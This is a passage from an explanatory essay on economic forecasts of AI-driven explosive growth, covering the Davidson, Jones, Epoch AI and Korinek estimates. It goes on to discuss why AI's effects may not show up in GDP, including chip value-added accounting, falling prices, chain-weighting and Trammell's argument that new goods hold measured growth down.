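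Jones also asked what 30% annual growth would involve. Incomes would rise about 700-fold in 25 years, while American incomes today are only about 100 times the level needed to survive. A larger fleet of self-driving cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster. AI might design a better theory of physics but have to wait years for the particle collider needed to test it. Pilots, doctors and airline owners would lobby against technologies that made their skills or planes worthless.

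Davidson answered that the economy could grow a great deal without new infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million a year, about 100 times average GWP per person. If AI raised everyone to that level in 18 years, growth would be about 30% a year. Jones replied that poor countries are poor largely because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and that nobody had explained how AI would fix these problems. Davidson thought a lack of skilled workers was also an important cause, which AI could address directly. Another weakness of the example is that rich people's consumption includes land in desirable locations and other people's time, and AI can't make 100 times as much of either.

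Jones and Davidson ended up closer than their opening positions suggest. Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a longer period, and Davidson agreed. In a later interview for Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, Jones accepted that robots with human physical and mental abilities could produce "really rapid growth". People still dispute whether such robots are coming and how much work they would leave undone.

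### Where Davidson's 30% comes from

Davidson reached his central estimate by multiplying rough guesses. He gave a 45% chance that by 2080 there would be a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any job a top human could do remotely. He gave an 80% chance that such AI would tend to produce explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would stop it. Multiplied together, these give 27%. He also gave a 2% chance of explosive growth if such AI doesn't arrive by then, which adds about one percentage point. The estimate is for income per person growing by more than 30% a year for more than ten years.

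Davidson wrote that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. The 45% is also a judgment from 2021. Someone who now considers a virtual worker by 2080 almost certain would get about 60% from the same calculation. The 75% matters more for that person, and Davidson says he did very little research on it.

### Work since 2021

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections and judged each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But any one of them would be enough to prevent it, so they concluded that explosive growth this century is only about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. They consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low.

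Epoch AI built a simulation of the world economy called GATE. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that world growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. They then made it harder for displaced workers to change tasks, made investors uncertain, and let AI companies capture only part of the value of their research. Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

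In the default version, the economy also grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call far too aggressive, and the optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion. Actual investment was a small fraction of that, so either investors were making a huge mistake or GATE leaves out something important. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that it omits robotics and the slow spread of technology through the economy. GATE is decent evidence that growth could speed up well before full automation, but it is a poor guide to when that would happen.

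Charles Jones, another growth economist, puts much more weight on bottlenecks, which he calls weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found that machines in the United States have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at individual tasks. Automation helps mainly by moving work from people to these faster-improving machines. According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, automation accounts for about half of past growth on Jones and Tonetti's figures, and they conclude that explosive growth may come, but with a delay of 75 years.

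Jones and Tonetti forecast that output will be 4% higher by 2040, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by then in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly because automation could come sooner than they assume.

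The same economist can reach very different answers by changing what he models. In September 2026 Anthropic published Korinek, Jones and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which has three scenarios for the United States up to 2030. In all three, automated research adds well under 1% to labor productivity because physical tasks hold it back. Korinek also wrote a 2026 paper with Davidson, Halperin and Houlden in which automated research makes growth explode. The Anthropic model can't produce that result because it leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

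### The range of forecasts

The lowest prominent forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US output in total over ten years. That is about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year.

| Forecast | Covers | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | Under 2% in total over ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti | United States | Output 4% higher by 2040; growth of 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario |
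| Korinek and colleagues | United States | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year by 2030 |
| Potlogea and Ho | World | 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated and added frictions |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | World | About even odds of 30% a year this century, if AI can do nearly all work |
| Davidson | World | About a 30% chance of growth above 30% a year by 2100 |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and leave out robots. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and output is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. If the American economy grew by 15.4% a year, it would double in just under five years. The United States produces about a quarter of GWP, so if the rest of the world kept growing at 3%, GWP would grow by only about 6% a year.

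## Would an AI transformation show up in GDP?

These forecasts all concern output as statisticians measure it, and AI could change the economy much more than those measurements show. Kokotajlo worried that GWP growth would speed up too late to serve as a warning. It might also never speed up much, even while AI remakes production. Statisticians might fail to record some of what AI companies and their customers produce, which better data would fix. But even if they recorded everything correctly, the way they combine many different goods into one number could still produce a low growth rate.

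### AI in the American figures for 2026

Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, so AI should affect American GDP early. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The average since 1947 is 3.1%. But one good quarter means little, because growth was about as fast in the second quarter of 2025 and had dropped to 0.2% by the end of that year. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), written when the estimate was still 3.4%, attributes most of the improvement on the previous quarter to businesses adding to their inventories.

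Investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the same quarter, according to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026). But GDP is domestic spending plus exports minus imports, and American companies import much of their AI hardware. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), estimates how much AI investment adds to growth after subtracting these imports. In the first quarter of 2026, spending on software, data centers, power and computers added 1.18 percentage points to GDP growth. Net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45, leaving 0.73 points of the total 2.1% growth. In the previous quarter, only 0.14 points remained after subtracting imports. These figures are rough because the official accounts have no category for AI, and the categories Soto and colleagues used include ordinary office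 computers.

Nearly all of this is spending on building AI rather than output from using it. Building a data center adds the same amount to GDP whether or not anyone later does anything useful with it. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga calculated in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) that services from the new data centers could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment had.

### The missing value of Nvidia's chips

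Subtracting imports makes sense if foreigners produced all of their value. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) shows that this is largely false for AI chips. In its example, the American company Nvidia designs a chip and pays contractors in Taiwan $10,000 to make it. Nvidia sells the chip for $40,000 to a foreign company, perhaps in Mexico, which builds it into a server. An American data center then pays $50,000 for the chip as part of the server. Of that $50,000, Nvidia added $30,000 and the foreign companies added $20,000.

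American statisticians add the data center's $50,000 to GDP as investment and subtract it as an import. They should also add $30,000 of net exports for Nvidia's contribution, but they compile goods exports from customs records, and the chip went from Taiwan to Mexico without crossing the American border. The $30,000 doesn't appear as an export of intellectual property either, because Nvidia pays its contractors rather than selling or licensing its designs to them.

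Taiwan's statisticians count only what the contractors earned, which is correct. The $30,000 therefore appears in no country's GDP, and so it is missing from GWP too:

| Value added per chip | Correct figure | Official figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $30,000 | $0 |
| Taiwan | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Server maker's country | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| World | $50,000 | $20,000 |

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, told Epoch AI that customs documents contain no information on such sales. Epoch AI used Nvidia's US operating income as a stand-in for the missing value and estimated that official figures had understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. If Nvidia's income keeps growing exponentially, the gap will reach almost two points by the end of 2028.

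That projection extends a boom for more than two years, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The present gap is also small, at less than 0.1 percentage points of GWP growth. The error affects measured growth only while Nvidia's share of the economy is rising. If the share levelled off, measured GDP would remain too low but would grow at the right rate.

International guidelines from 2025 call for counting sales like Nvidia's as American exports, but the BEA took five years to adopt the last set of changes. Economists can also add up incomes instead of spending, and that total includes Nvidia's profits. But it misses some other income, partly because people underreport their income to the tax authorities. In early 2026 it was 0.9% lower than GDP.

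### Falling prices, business customers and free products

A much larger discrepancy appears when economists try to measure what AI itself produces. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) treats American AI as a separate country that buys electricity and labor from humans and sells them its services. It estimates this country's GDP at about $250 billion in 2025, roughly the revenue of American passenger airlines. Most of the activity behind that figure was spending on AI computing, which came to $219 billion and had grown by about 144% a year.

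Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year. For a model of fixed ability, the price per unit of text fell by 97% a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer of a given quality fell by 94%, and a dollar bought about 16 times as much as a year earlier. Spending rose 2.4-fold, so the output of AI services grew about 39-fold. Training new models, which they assumed takes half of all computing, grew about ninefold.

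The growth in AI output has barely shown up in GDP, partly because prices fell nearly as fast as output rose, so AI companies' revenue grew far more slowly than their output. Computer chips followed the same pattern for decades. Another reason is that businesses buy much of the AI, and GDP counts only final products. When a law firm pays for AI, the benefit appears in GDP only if statisticians record more or better legal services. Statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so if the firm passes its savings on to clients as lower fees, they may record no gain.

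Many people also use AI for free. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) cites figures from May 2025 showing that about 97% of ChatGPT's weekly users had the free version. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson leads a project called GDP-B, which tries to value free products by asking people how much money they would accept to give them up.

Korinek and McKelvey measure quality mainly by scores on standard tests, so their 2,000% figure does not show how much more AI is worth to people. The economics blog Conversable Economist points out that extra speed and power may be worth little to users beyond a certain level. As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025 if all the improvement had passed into final products. They do not claim that the errors are yet large enough to change the headline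 figures much.

They worry that if AI starts to replace workers, customers will compare its price with human wages instead of with last year's model. The price might then stop falling, and previously unmeasured growth could suddenly appear in GDP. The price of computers and related equipment has already risen, at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026).

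### Hidden effects or small ones?

The simplest explanation for the modest GDP figures is that AI hasn't yet changed most of the economy. In June 2026, about 20% of the smallest American firms and 38% of those with at least 250 employees reported using AI in the previous two weeks, according to survey data the Federal Reserve published with *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026). Productivity was growing faster in the industries most exposed to AI, such as finance and information, than in others, but it had grown even faster in those industries in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

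In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also from the Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. They expect larger effects later.

Experiments find that AI makes people faster at particular tasks, but Soto and colleagues explain why this may not have raised total output much yet. A programmer who writes code 10% faster doesn't make the whole firm 10% more productive if the delays are elsewhere. Firms also took years to get measurable gains from earlier technologies of this kind. In these cases GDP shows little gain because the extra output doesn't exist yet, not because statisticians missed it.

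The productivity figures can't settle the question alone, because they rely on the same GDP data and would miss the same hidden output. The adoption survey avoids this problem and also suggests that most of the effect is still to come. Mismeasurement probably hides a few tenths of a percentage point of American growth now, and conceivably more.

### Adding apples to brass

Even with perfect records, it would be hard to add up unlike goods. Suppose an economy produces 3 units of apples and 3 of brass, each selling for $1. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of it and the same 3 units of apples. Output has tripled at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but has risen by only 36% at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50.

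The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that real GDP mostly measures growth in the goods that technology has changed least. Goods whose prices collapse, as transistor prices did, hardly count when economists calculate past GDP using recent prices. He concluded that the smooth historical growth of GDP is almost no evidence about whether AI progress will be smooth, because GDP could look smooth even after a sudden jump in AI.

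But American statisticians stopped relying on a single year's prices in 1996. They now use chain-weighting, which calculates growth over one short period at a time and then links the periods together. In each period, growth is an average across goods:

g = Σ σᵢ·gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i, and σᵢ is its share of spending at the time. In practice, the BEA calculates growth twice, once with the prices at the start of each period and once with the prices at the end, and takes the geometric mean of the two results. For apples and brass, output grows by a factor of √(3 × 1.36), or about 2.

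Chain-weighting answers part of Wentworth's objection, because brass counts heavily while it is still expensive. Its weight later falls from half of spending to a third, but only because people didn't buy enough extra brass to make up for the lower price. If they had bought 40 units, they would have spent more on brass than before, and its weight would have risen.

### Food and string quartets

Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks the remaining problem is much deeper than most economists realize. Trammell's *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) describes an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows by only 1% a year.

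People who have plenty to eat get little from more food, so they spend a growing share of their money on music. When quartets make up a quarter of spending, GDP growth is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 1%, or 4%. When they make up half, growth is 3%, and it eventually approaches 1%. Yet everyone has exactly as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well, so they are better off even though measured growth is lower.

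If the quartets later disappeared, people would be left with the same food as if nobody had invented them, but GDP would be lower. For example, if people had split their spending evenly between food and quartets for 20 years, GDP would have grown 1.8-fold, compared with 2.7-fold in an economy that had only made food. Losing the quartets would then reduce it further. Real GDP therefore depends on an economy's history as well as on what it now produces.

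Real GDP avoids these problems if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions however rich they are. Economists call such tastes common, homothetic preferences. In that case there is a measure of satisfaction, U, that doubles when people get twice as much of everything. Prices are proportional to Uᵢ, the extra satisfaction from one more unit of good i. If xᵢ is the quantity of that good, its share of spending is Uᵢ·xᵢ divided by the sum of the same product over all goods, and that sum equals U. Chain-weighted growth is then

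g = Σ Uᵢ·xᵢ·gᵢ / U

Since xᵢ·gᵢ is the yearly increase in good i, the numerator is the yearly increase in satisfaction, and g is the growth rate of U. But real people don't have such tastes, since a starving person spends a far larger share of their money on basic calories than a billionaire does. GDP-B surveys could put a value on free products, but they wouldn't remove this problem.

### Why new goods might hold growth down

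The example depends on the supply of new goods growing more slowly than that of old ones, which is often untrue. The supply of computer chips, for instance, has grown much faster than that of musical performances. Trammell gives two reasons why the supply of new goods could still grow more slowly. The more kinds of goods there are, the fewer researchers can work on each one. And if producers learn mainly by producing, they may improve slowly at making something that is still rare and expensive.

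Anyone can now read the *Canterbury Tales* online for free, so the supply of copies is effectively unlimited. That adds nothing to economic growth today, because readers spend their money on new books.

Trammell built a model in which every good has a date on which it becomes free, and its quantity rises toward infinity as that date approaches, much as total output does in Roodman's equation. People spend money only on goods that are less than a year from becoming free. A good with i years left has a spending weight of −4i·ln(i), and its quantity grows at a rate of −1/(i·ln(i)) a year. The two always multiply to 4, so GDP grows at a constant 400% a year. The 400% comes from the numbers Trammell chose. The main result is that GDP growth never accelerates, even though the quantity of every good rises toward infinity. He tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain why growth in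 the richest countries has been so steady.

This bottleneck, unlike the one in the cheese sandwich example, would remain even if robots could do everything, because people would keep moving their spending to whatever was newest and scarcest. If that kept measured growth low enough, a takeoff might never meet the doubling test.

### What GDP is still good for

GDP has been a good guide to prosperity. At any given time, people in countries with higher GDP per person are nearly always better off. Within one country, people are usually better off in a boom than in a recession, and they are better off now than a century ago, when GDP was far lower.

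Trammell accepts all of this but argues that it doesn't help us compare possible futures. Suppose the only open question is how many kinds of goods people will invent, and that with n kinds, long-run growth is 5/n percent a year. A world with five kinds grows at 1% and a world with one kind grows at 5%, but people are better off in the world with five. Within each world, richer countries and later centuries would still have a higher GDP, so GDP would look equally reliable in both.

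Trammell shows that faster growth needn't bring a better future, but not how often it fails to bring one. He says he can't offer a distribution of possible futures that everyone would accept.

### Trammell's forecast

Trammell thinks there is an even chance that growth will never exceed ten times its current rate. Davidson uses the same threshold for explosive growth, but Trammell sets no deadline. He gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, beaches, good governance or human company, will permanently hold growth below that level. If nothing does, he expects AI and robots to automate everything, but still sees a one-in-four chance that growth stays below the threshold. Together these give 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3, or one half. The estimates are rough guesses, but halving the one-in-three chance would still leave a 38% chance that growth never exceeds the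 threshold.

Trammell also takes far faster growth seriously. Once robots build robots, the limit on growth is how quickly they reproduce. An octopus can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year, and Trammell sees no reason why robots couldn't eventually reproduce faster. If people reinvested a fifth of output, even the octopus's rate would mean growth more than a million times faster than today's. Robots that worked 100 times as fast as people might also fit a thousand years of inventions into ten years. Trammell is so uncertain about growth under full automation that his middle 50% of outcomes runs from ten times today's rate to a trillion times.

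Some of the limits he lists would limit measured GDP more than the economy itself. If a shortage of beaches were holding down GDP growth, a ban on renting them out would make GDP grow explosively, even though people would be worse off.

### Substitutes for GDP

Going back to fixed prices wouldn't help. If the oceans turned into orange juice, GDP at last year's prices would be enormous, but people would gain little besides free orange juice. Trammell doubts that any one number could replace GDP for every purpose. He would look at energy consumption to track how fast civilization is using up the universe's resources. For tracking how well off people are, he suggests improving on an index he and Charles Jones devised, which combines interest rates with the value people place on staying alive.

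He concedes that GDP might be a reasonable measure of how fast the world seems to be changing, if people notice most what they spend most on. Someone who spends most of their money on new things would then notice mainly how fast those things were changing, and might think about an unlimited supply of food as little as readers now think about free copies of Chaucer.
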